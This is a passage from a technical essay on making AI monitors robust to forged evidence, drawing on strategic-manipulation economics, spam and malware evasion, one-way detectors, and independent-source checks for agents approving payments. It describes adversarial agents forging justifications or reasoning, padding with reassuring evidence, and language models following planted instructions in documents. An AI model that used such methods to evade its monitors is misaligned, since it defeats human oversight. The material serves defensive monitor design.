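The first term is the error from reacting too weakly to real differences in ability, the second comes from the noise, and the third from the drilling. The college can choose b in three ways:

- It can ignore drilling and minimise the first two terms, which gives b = 0.50.
- It can keep adjusting the weight to the scores it receives. The best weight for scores that applicants have already distorted is 1/(2 + b²), so the adjusting stops when b = 1/(2 + b²), at 0.453. This is the equilibrium without commitment.
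- It can announce a weight and stick to it, having worked out how applicants will respond. It then minimises all three terms, which gives b = 0.424.

The table also covers a case in which the scholarship matters five times as much to the applicants, so that they drill five times as much at any given weight:

| Choice of weight | Weight | Error | Weight, stakes five times as high | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
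| Don't use the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore drilling | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| Equilibrium without commitment | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0.266 | 0.734 |
| Commitment | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.715 |

With high stakes, a college that ignores drilling does worse than one that discards the scores. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for distortion at all, and commitment adds only a little. It adds more when the signal has no noise of its own. In Frankel and Kartik's example of that kind, the weight on the signal is 1 if distortion is ignored, 0.68 in equilibrium and 0.59 with commitment, and commitment lowers the error from 0.318 to 0.289. They prove that the best committed weight is always below the equilibrium weight, but that it is at least about 79% of the equilibrium weight if capacity for distortion is unrelated to quality.

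Giving the scores slightly less than the equilibrium weight reduces the college's error, which has two parts. The first is the error that would remain even if the college used the distorted scores in the best way, and the second is the error added by not doing so. At the equilibrium weight of 0.453, the first part is 0.5466 and the second is zero. At 0.424, the first falls to 0.5412 and the second rises to 0.0027. The second part is at its minimum at equilibrium, so a small cut in the weight barely raises it, while the scores immediately become more informative.

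The college will regret its promise, because once applicants have prepared for a weight of 0.424, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.459, and the college will notice. But if applicants expect the college to raise the weight, they drill more, and the weight ends up at 0.453 after all. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to end up at that weight too, since each has little influence on how much applicants drill and so little reason to keep its own weight lower.

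A company that monitors its own agents has no such competitors, so it may find it easier to commit to a strict rule. It will still be tempted to relax the rule once forging has become rare.

### Several signals

Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the model to any number of signals. Each signal j has an intrinsic level, which is how it would read without distortion, and each person has a separate ability δⱼ to distort it. Shifting signal j by dⱼ costs the person dⱼ²/(2δⱼ). One more point on the signal gains the person bⱼ, the signal's weight, and costs dⱼ/δⱼ. The person stops when the two are equal, which gives

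dⱼ = bⱼδⱼ.

So people distort every signal that counts, as they do whenever costs are quadratic.

In Ball's main setting, the organisation that computes the score doesn't make the decision. For example, a credit bureau combines a borrower's data into one number, and a bank that sees only this number sets the loan terms. The bureau can commit to a formula, but the bank will interpret the score in whatever way benefits it most. Ball compares this with a bank that sees every signal and commits to nothing, and with a bank that can commit to its own decisions.

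In one of Ball's examples there are two equally noisy signals, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much. Ball's equations give these weights and errors:

| Arrangement | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion ignored | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Bank sees both signals, no commitment | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Bank sees only the bureau's score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
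| Bank commits to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The bureau's formula gives the first signal too much weight and the second too little. If the bank could see the signals behind the score after borrowers had responded to the formula, it would choose weights of 0.335 and 0.289. The bureau can't lower both weights, because the bank would recognise that they were too low and scale the score up, and borrowers would expect this. The bank has to be willing to use the score without rescaling it, so the bureau offsets a low weight on one signal with a high weight on the other. A bank that can commit doesn't face this constraint. It gives each signal less weight than the bureau does, and in this example it underweights both.

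The same distinction may matter for an AI monitor that passes a single suspicion score to a human reviewer. If the reviewer learns that the score is cautious by design and corrects for it, the caution has no effect.

Which signals should the designer underweight most? When the signals' errors are unrelated, Ball shows that the answer depends on the ratio

σε³ / σδ,

where σε is the size of the signal's ordinary noise and σδ measures how much people differ in their ability to distort it. The lower the ratio, the further the weight should fall below the one that would be best after the fact. Uneven ability lowers the ratio, as one would expect. But so does accuracy, and because of the cube, halving a signal's noise affects the ranking as much as making people's abilities eight times as uneven.

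Suppose people can distort two signals equally well, with σδ = 1 for both, but one has half as much noise as the other. A designer who can commit to weights in advance gives the accurate signal a weight of 0.449 and the noisy one 0.258. The best weights after the fact would be 0.534 and 0.226. The designer still gives the accurate signal more weight than the noisy one, but less than would be best after the fact, because a higher weight would attract more distortion and the error from distortion rises with the fourth power of the weight. The biometric locks had a similar weakness, since the accurate fingerprint matcher had so much influence that even a poor fake could open the door.

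### When distortion can be subtracted

All these error formulas contain the variance of people's ability to distort, but not its average. If everyone can distort a signal equally, the designer can subtract the distortion, much as the designer in Hu et al. cancels it by raising the threshold. Ball proves that the equilibrium then reveals as much as undistorted signals would, however large the distortion.

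Suppose instead that half the applicants can add 40 points to a test score by drilling and the other half can add none. An applicant who scores 100 may then have an undistorted score of 100 or 60, and subtracting points can't show which. So a signal can deserve its full weight even if everyone inflates it freely, while one that most people can't change may deserve much less because a few people can change it a lot. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about search engines and tests, that the harm comes from some people gaming them more than others.

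Subtracting the effect of drilling from scores works only if the scores have room to rise. If the highest possible score is 100 and drilling brings everyone with a natural score above 80 to the maximum, the college can no longer rank its best applicants, even though all of them drilled equally well. Frankel and Kartik find that giving the score less weight also helps in a simple model with a maximum score. Many of a monitor's signals, such as the clean justifications in the worked example, are at the top of their scale most of the time.

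Even where subtraction works, people still put effort into distorting the signals. Lower weights reduce that effort, which is a reason to prefer them apart from accuracy.

### A phone app in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe is the first test of such a rule on people with a real incentive to game it. They ran the test in Kenya, where lenders' apps record how applicants use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind at the time, and borrowers had already learned to game the scores. According to a Bloomberg story quoted in the paper, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished.

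The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and tested it on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them, such as their income or intelligence. The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received the same payment, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
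2. In weeks with a simple challenge, the app paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. An example is 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.
3. In weeks with a complex challenge, the app offered, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the person was a high earner. Some people learned only the goal. Others also saw the weight of each behaviour and had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

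The simple challenges measured how hard each behaviour is to distort. If a small reward produces a large change, the behaviour must be cheap to change. The researchers assumed, as Ball does, that the cost rises with the square of the change, so that a reward of r cents per action changes a behaviour by r/c, where c is its cost parameter. The data fitted this fairly well, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. The last column of the table follows from the estimates:

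| Behaviour | Cost parameter c | Change per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts were easy to change, and calls were harder. Behaviour that depends on other people was usually harder to change than behaviour that doesn't. Complex measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were usually harder to change than simple counts. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the general pattern makes sense.

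People also differed in how easily they could distort their data. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the variation had causes that the researchers couldn't observe. Behaviours that were hard to change tended to be hard for everyone, while those that were easy on average varied much more from person to person. Uneven distortion is the reason to give a signal less weight, so the results from Kenya partly support the simple rule of giving less weight to easy signals.

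The researchers then compared two ways of fitting a rule that could use only three behaviours. They fitted the standard rule as closely as possible to the control weeks, and designed the robust rule to account for how people would respond to it. For income, the standard rule used texts sent, texts received and calls made. The robust rule put almost three quarters less weight on texts sent and only 13% less on calls, and it replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which are somewhat harder to change.

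Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical errors in the payments were:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| People knew only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the undisclosed standard rule, and 11% higher than its own error when undisclosed. A designer who has to publish the rule can therefore avoid more than half of the increase in error by choosing the robust one.

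The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all characteristics together (p = 0.021) but not for income alone. The rules were also poor predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The average payment was less than $4, so an error of $4 is large. The experiment is good evidence about how much noise gaming adds and how far a designer can reduce it, but it provides little evidence about how well a robust credit score would identify reliable borrowers.

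The researchers' model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual figure. For the standard rule it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Simulated attacks on biometric locks also tended to exaggerate the damage, so a designer who relies on such a model may give up more accuracy than necessary. Such a model still seems good enough for ranking candidate rules.

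Measuring these costs took weeks of randomised payments, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. Estimates based on these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule using the estimates still achieved most of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence. An overseer with no data on forging might therefore do better with educated guesses than with no estimates, though one success in two cases is weak evidence.

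### Why ordinary regularisation doesn't help

Regularisation is a standard engineering method for shrinking weights. It adds a penalty for large weights when a computer fits a rule, so that the rule doesn't pick up accidental patterns in a small data set. The standard rule in Kenya used LASSO, a common form of regularisation that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes.

LASSO reduces the weights that contribute least to accuracy in the training data, which researchers collected when nobody was gaming the rule. Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with two unrelated behaviours. The first has a true weight of 1.4 and is easy to change, and the second has a true weight of 1 and is eight times as hard to change. LASSO subtracts the same amount from both. When the first weight has fallen to 0.4, the second is zero, and the rule depends entirely on the behaviour that is easier to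 distort. The robust method instead shifts weight toward the behaviour that is harder to change. More training data wouldn't help LASSO, because the problem doesn't come from chance variation in the data.

In another of their simulations, the most predictive of three behaviours is also the easiest to change, and half of the people find distortion ten times as easy as the other half do. An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. The robust rule has errors of 7.27 and 6.86, so a designer who compared the two only on training data would choose the wrong one.

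Dropping the easily distorted behaviours is simpler but discards useful information. In the researchers' simulations, it did worse than the robust method, and in extreme cases it left no behaviour predictive enough to use.

### When mainly bad actors forge

These models make two assumptions that are doubtful for AI monitors. They assume that everybody distorts the signals to get a higher score and, explicitly in Ball's case, that the ability to distort is unrelated to quality. But an agent doing honest work has little reason to forge anything, while an adversary may depend on forgery. Subtracting the distortion then fails even if all adversaries forge equally well, because the overseer would have to subtract it from the bad actions only, without knowing which actions are bad.

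Frankel and Kartik allow distortion to be related to quality. In one of their examples, less scrupulous online sellers may both cut corners on their products and pay for fake reviews. If the worst sellers inflate their ratings most, the ratings move closer together but can stay in the right order. The platform should then react more strongly to the remaining differences. If the distortion is mild, the best weight can even be higher than it would be without distortion, contrary to the usual advice to lower it.

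Committing to a weight can also matter far more in this case. In one extreme example, quality and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.999, and a seller with one standard deviation more gaming ability than average gains an extra 0.26 standard deviations of quality in the ratings when the weight is 1. A platform that commits to a weight of about 1.8 makes almost no error. A platform that keeps adjusting its weight finds the ratings bunched together and raises the weight to spread them out. Bad sellers then have more to gain from fake reviews, and the ratings bunch together even more. The process ends at a weight of about 3.8, where the error is 97% of what it would be with no ratings. Few real cases will be so neat, but refitting a rule mechanically is risky when the bad actors are the ones who forge.

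Reacting more strongly only works if forged readings still differ from honest ones. When a forged justification reads as clean as an honest one, there is no difference to magnify, and the overseer needs the likelihood ratio adjusted for forging instead. In these models of scholarships and credit limits, every extra point is also worth something, whereas an adversary facing a monitor only needs the total to fall below the review threshold and gains nothing from a better score. So it would be a mistake to take exact weights for a monitor from these formulas. But the weight of a signal still affects how much people distort it, and a designer should choose the weight with this in mind.

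### When a harder signal attracts more gaming

Instead of giving a signal less weight, a designer can try to make it harder to distort. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that this can increase gaming rather than reduce it, depending on what people gain from a good reading.

When a signal is used to set a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, partly improving the signal increases gaming if most of its variation comes from gaming. Employers and lenders put little trust in such a signal, so people have little reason to distort it. Improving it leaves fewer opportunities for gaming, but the added trust has a larger effect.

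A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let g be how far one unit of effort moves the signal, and suppose that real quality contributes a variance of 1 to the signal and gaming contributes g². The best weight for the signal is then 1/(1 + g²), and one unit of effort earns

g / (1 + g²).

At g = 3, a unit of effort earns 0.30. If the designer makes the signal harder to game, so that g falls to 2, the same effort earns 0.40, and at g = 1 it earns 0.50. Further improvement reduces the reward only when g is below 1, where gaming accounts for less than half of the variation. At g = 0.5, the reward is back to 0.40.

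Gans and Kominers find that an improvement never backfires if the reading decides who gets a fixed number of places. The top ten applicants get the ten places whether or not anyone trusts the ranking, so greater trust doesn't make a place more valuable. They also derive conditions under which more gaming improves the matching of people to positions.

A monitor that weights each signal by its reliability is closer to the case with prices. Suppose a developer makes an agent's written reasoning somewhat harder to forge, and the monitor then gives it much more weight. An adversary who previously had no reason to forge it may now find it worth the effort. The developer could avoid this by not raising the weight until the improvement is large. A team that reviews the 50 most suspicious actions each day is closer to the case with fixed places, although an adversary there wants to stay off the list.

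## Rules under which reassuring evidence cannot cancel an alarm

Giving an easily forged signal less weight doesn't help much if an adversary can add unlimited reassuring evidence. Spammers do this by padding their messages with words typical of honest mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and block a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. In the simpler filter, naive Bayes, each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the filter uses the same rule as the monitor in the worked example.

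An attacker with no access to the filters could get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes by adding 112 words to each message, and past the other filter by adding 149. An attacker who could first send test messages needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively. The second filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam at the same false alarm rate, but it gave a few words very large negative weights. Adding the strongest of them lowered a typical spam message's score by 63% of the amount needed to get it through. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews later experiments in which added words still greatly reduced the accuracy of common filters.

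Smaller weights on reassuring words only force a spammer to add more of them. If a message scores s points above the threshold and each reassuring word lowers the score by w, the message passes once the spammer adds more than s/w of these words. Halving w doubles the number needed, which hardly matters to a spammer. Neural networks often have the same weakness. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that the first layer of a typical malware-detecting network adds together the lists of numbers for the features it finds, so harmless features can cancel incriminating ones.

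### What makes a rule one-way

In a one-way rule, added evidence can never lower the score. If S is the set of items that a detector has found and o is any set of further items, the score f has to satisfy

f(S and o together) ≥ f(S).

Mathematicians call such a rule monotone. A designer can get one by setting all negative weights to zero, or by taking the maximum instead of the sum. Suppose a file contains two incriminating items with weights of 3 and 1, and an adversary adds three harmless items with weights of −2 each:

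| Rule | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | −0.4 |
| Sum, negative weights set to zero | 4 | 4 |
| Average, negative weights set to zero | 2 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |

An average isn't one-way even without negative weights, because items that count for nothing still dilute it.

A one-way rule, such as a network without negative weights, also can't learn exceptions, even correct and useful ones. An ordinary classifier might learn that a file with features A and B is malware unless it also has feature C. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, explains that an adversary can exploit this exception by adding C to a malicious file.

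### What one-way detectors cost

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors in the usual way, except that they reset any negative weight to zero after each training step. Harmless features still play a part in training, because they help to determine how much incriminating evidence should be enough for an alarm, but they can't lower a file's score afterwards. The researchers then let an adversary who knew everything about each detector add content to malware or spam:

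| Detector | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, one-way | Accuracy without attack, ordinary | Accuracy without attack, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network on raw bytes | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 data | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 data | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Adding seven words per message defeated the ordinary filter on the 2006 data, and adding four defeated it on the 2007 data. The one-way malware detectors lost accuracy mainly because they missed more malware. The neural network, for example, detected 88.8% of unaltered malware instead of 97.2%.

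Kouzemtchenko's results for Android malware were better. Additions got 96.7% of malware past an ordinary network and none past the one-way version. Both missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but the restriction raised the false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalizing negative weights instead of banning them, and the best of these networks did worse on every measure than the one with the ban.

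These guarantees apply only to an adversary who adds things and never removes them. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) checked which features of an existing Windows malware detector fit this assumption. File operations are safe to use because a program can easily read an extra file and ignore the contents, but ransomware can't avoid reading the files it encrypts. Internet addresses are unsafe because an attacker can easily replace one with another. The researchers redefined some features to make them safe. For example, the original detector recorded which packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, had produced a file. Attackers can switch packers, so the new detector records only whether a file was packed. About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained.

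On average over five test dates, the one-way detector caught 61.9% of malware and an ordinary detector caught 74.6%, both with false alarm rates of about 1%. Incer and colleagues call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Some of the drop probably occurs because only the ordinary detector could use the discarded features, so the one-way rule alone may reduce detection by less.

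Running both detectors and flagging a file if either one flagged it recovered most of the loss. With stricter thresholds, which kept the combined false alarm rate at about 1%, the pair caught 73% of malware. The one-way detector caught 56%, and no number of easy changes can hide those files. An adversary could still hide the other 17% that the pair caught. This seems a good arrangement for a company that doesn't know how many of its adversaries bother to forge signals.

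### Why robust detectors are one-way

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start with a list of changes that the adversary can make, and call a detector robust if no sequence of these changes can turn a verdict of "malicious" into "benign". They prove that a one-way classifier is robust if the changes can only raise its features. They also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a one-way classifier on suitably redefined features. This includes detectors that withstand additions but are not one-way on their original features.

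An extreme case illustrates the converse. Suppose the only feature is the detector's own verdict, 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". The adversary can't lower this feature because the detector is robust, and a classifier that repeats it is one-way.

This guarantees that suitable features exist, but finding them is hard. For example, an attacker can lower the count of one Windows command for opening files by replacing it with an equivalent command. Neither command's count is therefore safe to use alone, but their sum is. Gimenez and colleagues built a system that learns such combinations from examples of attacks.

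Their experiments show that a one-way classifier also needs features that are hard to lower. They ran eight ready-made attacks against 200 pieces of malware. With a standard set of features, a one-way network withstood all eight attacks for only 71.5% of the malware, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. Some of these features are proportions, such as the share of a file's text made up of a given character, and an attacker can lower them by adding to the file. With 40 features chosen because they are hard to lower, the one-way network withstood every attack, but it ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 69% of the time.

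An ordinary classifier made of many decision trees did much better on the same 40 features. It ranked the files correctly 94.6% of the time and withstood the attacks for 98.5% of the malware. Gimenez and colleagues consider this the best trade-off in that comparison, so the choice of signals can matter more than the choice of rule. But each attack had only 60 seconds per file, and an adversary with more time might find weaknesses that a one-way rule would have prevented.

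### Interpreting each item before taking the maximum

Herzog and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by improving what happens before the evidence is combined. Their detector for Android malware, MalSets, works as follows:

1. Ordinary software lists the app's features as strings of text, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A typical app has about 200.
2. A general-purpose language model converts each string into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content.
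3. A small neural network converts each list into scores on 200 channels, none of them negative.
4. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest score that any string received.
5. It adds up the 200 highest scores, using only positive weights.

Adding a string can only raise a channel's highest score or leave it unchanged, so the total never falls. Different kinds of incriminating evidence can still add up, because the maximum applies only within each channel.

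Steps 2 and 3 can be as complicated as the designer likes and don't have to be one-way. They let MalSets use the full text of a string, including names that weren't in its training data. This matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new. However, MalSets processes each string separately from the app's other strings. Otherwise, an adversary might add a string that made an incriminating one look harmless.

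Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets and other detectors on apps from Google Play, with 30 months of test data. Five families of attack could each add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a piece of malware. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 without attacks, and the share of detected malware that evaded each detector under the strongest attack:

| Detector | F1 score | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
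| DeepDrebin, an ordinary network from 2017 | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with no negative weights | 13.1 | 0% |
| One-way decision trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 0% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector in the test | 43.6 | 100% |
| MalSets with an unrestricted final step | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets is slightly better than DeepDrebin and far better than the other one-way detectors. But it would score 25% higher without the one-way rule, so most of the progress comes from a better detector, and the rule still lowers the score considerably. The zeros in the last column follow from the mathematics, so the attacks mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The unrestricted version shows that taking maxima isn't enough if a later step can still turn a higher score into a lower suspicion.

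A one-way detector can't avoid some errors. If a harmless app has all the features of a piece of malware and some others, the detector has to give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector recognised only 10,000 strings, but for only 3% when it could use every string. More detailed evidence therefore reduces these unavoidable errors.

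An AI monitor could use the same design by having a language model judge each tool call separately and then combining the highest scores. The model would have to judge each call without the agent's explanation, which would sometimes make a harmless call look worse than it is. It could also miss harm that arises only from several calls together.

### The worked example under a one-way rule

In the worked example, a clean justification (signal B) lowers the monitor's score by 1.56, and clean written reasoning (C) lowers it by 2.20. The rule becomes one-way if every reassuring reading counts as zero. An alarm from the record check (A) then adds 4.50 to the score, a suspicious justification adds 2.77, and suspicious reasoning adds 2.20.

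The old threshold of 2.40 would now be too low, because a suspicious justification alone would exceed it. With a threshold of 4, the monitor reviews an action if A raises an alarm, or if B and C both look suspicious:

| | Original rule | One-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught if nobody forges | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| Bad actions caught if the adversary always forges both texts | 0% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 0.64% | 1.5% |
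| Harmless actions in review, per 10,000 actions | 63 | 148 |
| Effort to hide an action with three incriminating readings | 3 units | 21 units |

The last row assumes each signal is as hard to forge as before. Protecting the records better did not help the company under the original rule, but it does now, because the adversary has to forge A to hide such an action.

If the company kept the original rule but lowered its threshold for the product of the ratios from 11 to 2, the monitor would review the same actions as under the one-way rule. The two remedies differ once another signal is added. Suppose the monitor also checks the agent's log messages, and a clean message has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. When A raises an alarm and everything the agent wrote looks clean, the product falls from 2.1 to about 1.05, which is below the threshold, so the alarm is canceled again. The one-way rule would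 keep the alarm no matter how many clean texts the agent wrote.

Only the first half of the one-way rule withstands forging. An adversary can rewrite a suspicious justification to look clean, which removes incriminating evidence instead of adding reassuring evidence. This makes the second half, which covers actions with two suspicious texts, similar to the ordinary detector in Incer and colleagues' pair. It catches another 7.2% of bad actions if nobody forges but none if the adversary always does, and it accounts for 49 of the 148 harmless actions in review. If the company wants at least a 10% chance that a reviewed action is bad, the second half is worth keeping as long as the adversary forges both texts on fewer than about a quarter of bad actions.

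A one-way rule is the extreme case of discounting a signal that may be forged, because it gives clean text no credit. It can be applied without estimating how often text is forged, but it also ignores honest explanations that could have justified cancelling an alarm.

### Suppressed alarms and false alarms

Microsoft explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a one-way model. Adding content sometimes removes them indirectly. Fleshman and colleagues found that 0.6% of malware evaded their one-way network, and they traced these evasions to the filler that the network puts at the end of short files. Malware files in the training data were smaller on average, so the network had learned to treat filler as a weak sign of malware. Adding content to a file displaced some of the filler, which moved a few files from just above the threshold to below it.

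Spammers also remove evidence directly, for example by writing "vi@gra" instead of "Viagra". Herzog and colleagues exclude such disguises from their guarantee. Likewise, a one-way monitor doesn't help if an agent can edit the supplier list or make a payment through a system that the record check doesn't cover. It also misses the 10% of bad actions that the record check doesn't flag, if neither text looks suspicious.

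When any single signal can trigger a review, each added signal can add false alarms. Five independent signals with a false alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 4.9%, and twenty have a combined rate of 18%. To keep the combined rate at 1% with five signals, the designer has to reduce each signal's rate to about 0.2%, and the stricter thresholds miss more bad actions. The combined rate is lower when signals tend to raise false alarms on the same cases. In one of Incer and colleagues' pairs, detectors with false alarm rates of 0.56% and 0.79% had a combined rate of 1.10%, compared with the 1.35% expected if they were independent. Even so, a weak signal that would improve a rule based on the sum of the signals' scores may not be worth adding to a rule of this kind.

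One-way rules also make it easier for someone to get good actions blocked. Incer and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because few people gain from making a harmless program look like malware, but a supplier might well gain if a monitor blocked payments to a competitor. Anyone who can set off the alarm, perhaps by planting a note, can stop a payment, and the agent can't clear the alarm even with a good explanation. It is therefore safer to send the action to a person for review than to block it automatically.

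### Reassuring evidence that is hard to forge

A one-way rule only has to ignore reassuring evidence that an adversary could produce. Incer and colleagues' detector treats the lack of a digital signature from a company such as Microsoft or Dell as incriminating, which lets it trust programs that have one. An attacker can easily remove a signature, but that makes the program look worse, and getting one for malware is very hard. The researchers accepted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, then checked each signer by hand.

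Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a similar proposal for spam. The filter would trust a word only if an attacker is unlikely to guess whether it belongs to the recipient's vocabulary. Common words would count as neutral, so a list of ordinary polite words would not help a message, but mentioning an obscure hobby that the recipient often writes about, for example, still could.

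For the payments in the worked example, the equivalent might be a manager's approval in a system that the agent can't write to. Suppose the manager has approved 80% of the harmless payments that set off the record check, and 1% of the bad ones because somebody deceived the manager. If an approval can cancel the alarm, the record check sends about 20 harmless actions to review in every 10,000 actions, instead of 99. The monitor misses at most about one of the 90 bad actions that the record check catches. But the monitor has to look up the approval itself, because an agent can claim to have one as easily as it can write any other justification.

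## Signals that can be forged together

If three language models check a payment against the same invoice e-mail, an attacker who forges the e-mail can change all three verdicts at once. The forgery takes the same effort whether one model reads the e-mail or ten do. That effort is therefore a property of the source, meaning the independent origin of the evidence, and an overseer who adds it up signal by signal will count it several times.

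Accountants have long relied on independent checks. Zanolini lists their usual controls: a company checks each payment against records the requester doesn't control, matches the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, confirms changed bank details independently, and divides duties between employees. AI monitors seldom do the same. In nearly all the designs Zanolini reviewed, every monitor reads the same record of the agent's behaviour.

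### Counting sources

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures a group of reviewers by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough of them to approve an action. Suppose an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers rely on the same data feed. A single fault in the feed can reach all three, so the measure is 1. Adding reviewers doesn't help if three approvals still suffice, and neither does using a different model for each reviewer, because three of them still share the feed. Tracing the data further back can only lower the measure, for example when two separate data services turn out to query the same database.

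*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar count to individual facts. For each piece of evidence, it identifies the origins that would compromise it if corrupted, then looks for the smallest set of origins that would compromise all the evidence. If the United Nations puts a company on its sanctions list and two countries copy the entry, three lists name the company, but corrupting the UN's list compromises all three. An overseer who knows how hard each origin is to corrupt could look for the set that is easiest to corrupt instead of the smallest.

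Independent confirmation is scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions and found that about three quarters were listed by only one authority. About 15% were listed by three or more, which is an upper bound on the share with that many independent listings, since some authorities copy each other. Among 450 packages from the software registry npm, 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of where their code came from, but two of the three depended on GitHub, so no package had more than two independent confirmations.

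Independent sources can help a great deal where they exist. Pandey and colleagues had five language models prepare payments from five documents, one of which contained planted instructions. Four of the models followed the instructions every time. When these models read all the documents together and acted on their own conclusions, they made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. A system that read each document separately and tolerated at most one dissenting document made no wrong payments. But the researchers designed the test documents to be independent. Details with only one source, often including the account number, require a list that the company has approved in advance.

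### Which monitors can fail together

Engineers who run a service on several machines use a more general method that goes back to the computer scientists Malkhi and Reiter. The engineers list the sets of machines that may fail together, then look for a rule that works no matter which of those sets fails. Zanolini applies this method to monitors but keeps two lists, because an attack can make a monitor approve a bad action or block a good one. A rule is called safe if it never lets a bad action through and live if it never stops a good one.

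Suppose a company uses three monitors to check each payment. One language model compares the payment with the invoice, and another compares it with the supplier's website. The third monitor is a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the account number and amount with the company's accounting record. For any payment, an attacker can either forge one of the three sources or plant a note that makes both language models block the payment.

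To be safe, the company has to require two approvals, because a forged source can make the one monitor that reads it approve a fraud. But when a note makes both language models block a correct payment, only the rule engine approves, and a live rule would have to accept that single approval. If an attacker instead forges the accounting record, the rule engine alone approves a fraud. The company receives the same three verdicts in both cases, so no rule can decide both correctly.

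Replacing one of the language models with a second rule engine solves the problem. A note and a forged source then each affect only one monitor, so requiring two approvals is both safe and live.

In general, Zanolini shows that a safe and live rule exists exactly when this condition holds:

no set that can be made to approve a bad action + no set that can be made to block a good one = all the monitors.

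For every such pair of sets, at least one monitor must belong to neither. The two attacks don't have to happen on the same payment. The condition assumes that every monitor receives the same version of the action. If an agent can show different versions to different monitors, the problem is harder. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) gives the classical requirement for that case, which is that no three listed sets together cover the whole system.

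### Twelve monitors on payment approval

Zanolini tested these ideas with four small language models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) and three sources: an invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the accounting system, and the supplier's website. Each model checked payments against each source separately, which gave twelve monitors. All twelve also read the request, the payment details and the agent's justification. The attacker could add text to the justification, or add text or false details to one of the sources. It tried to get either a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked.

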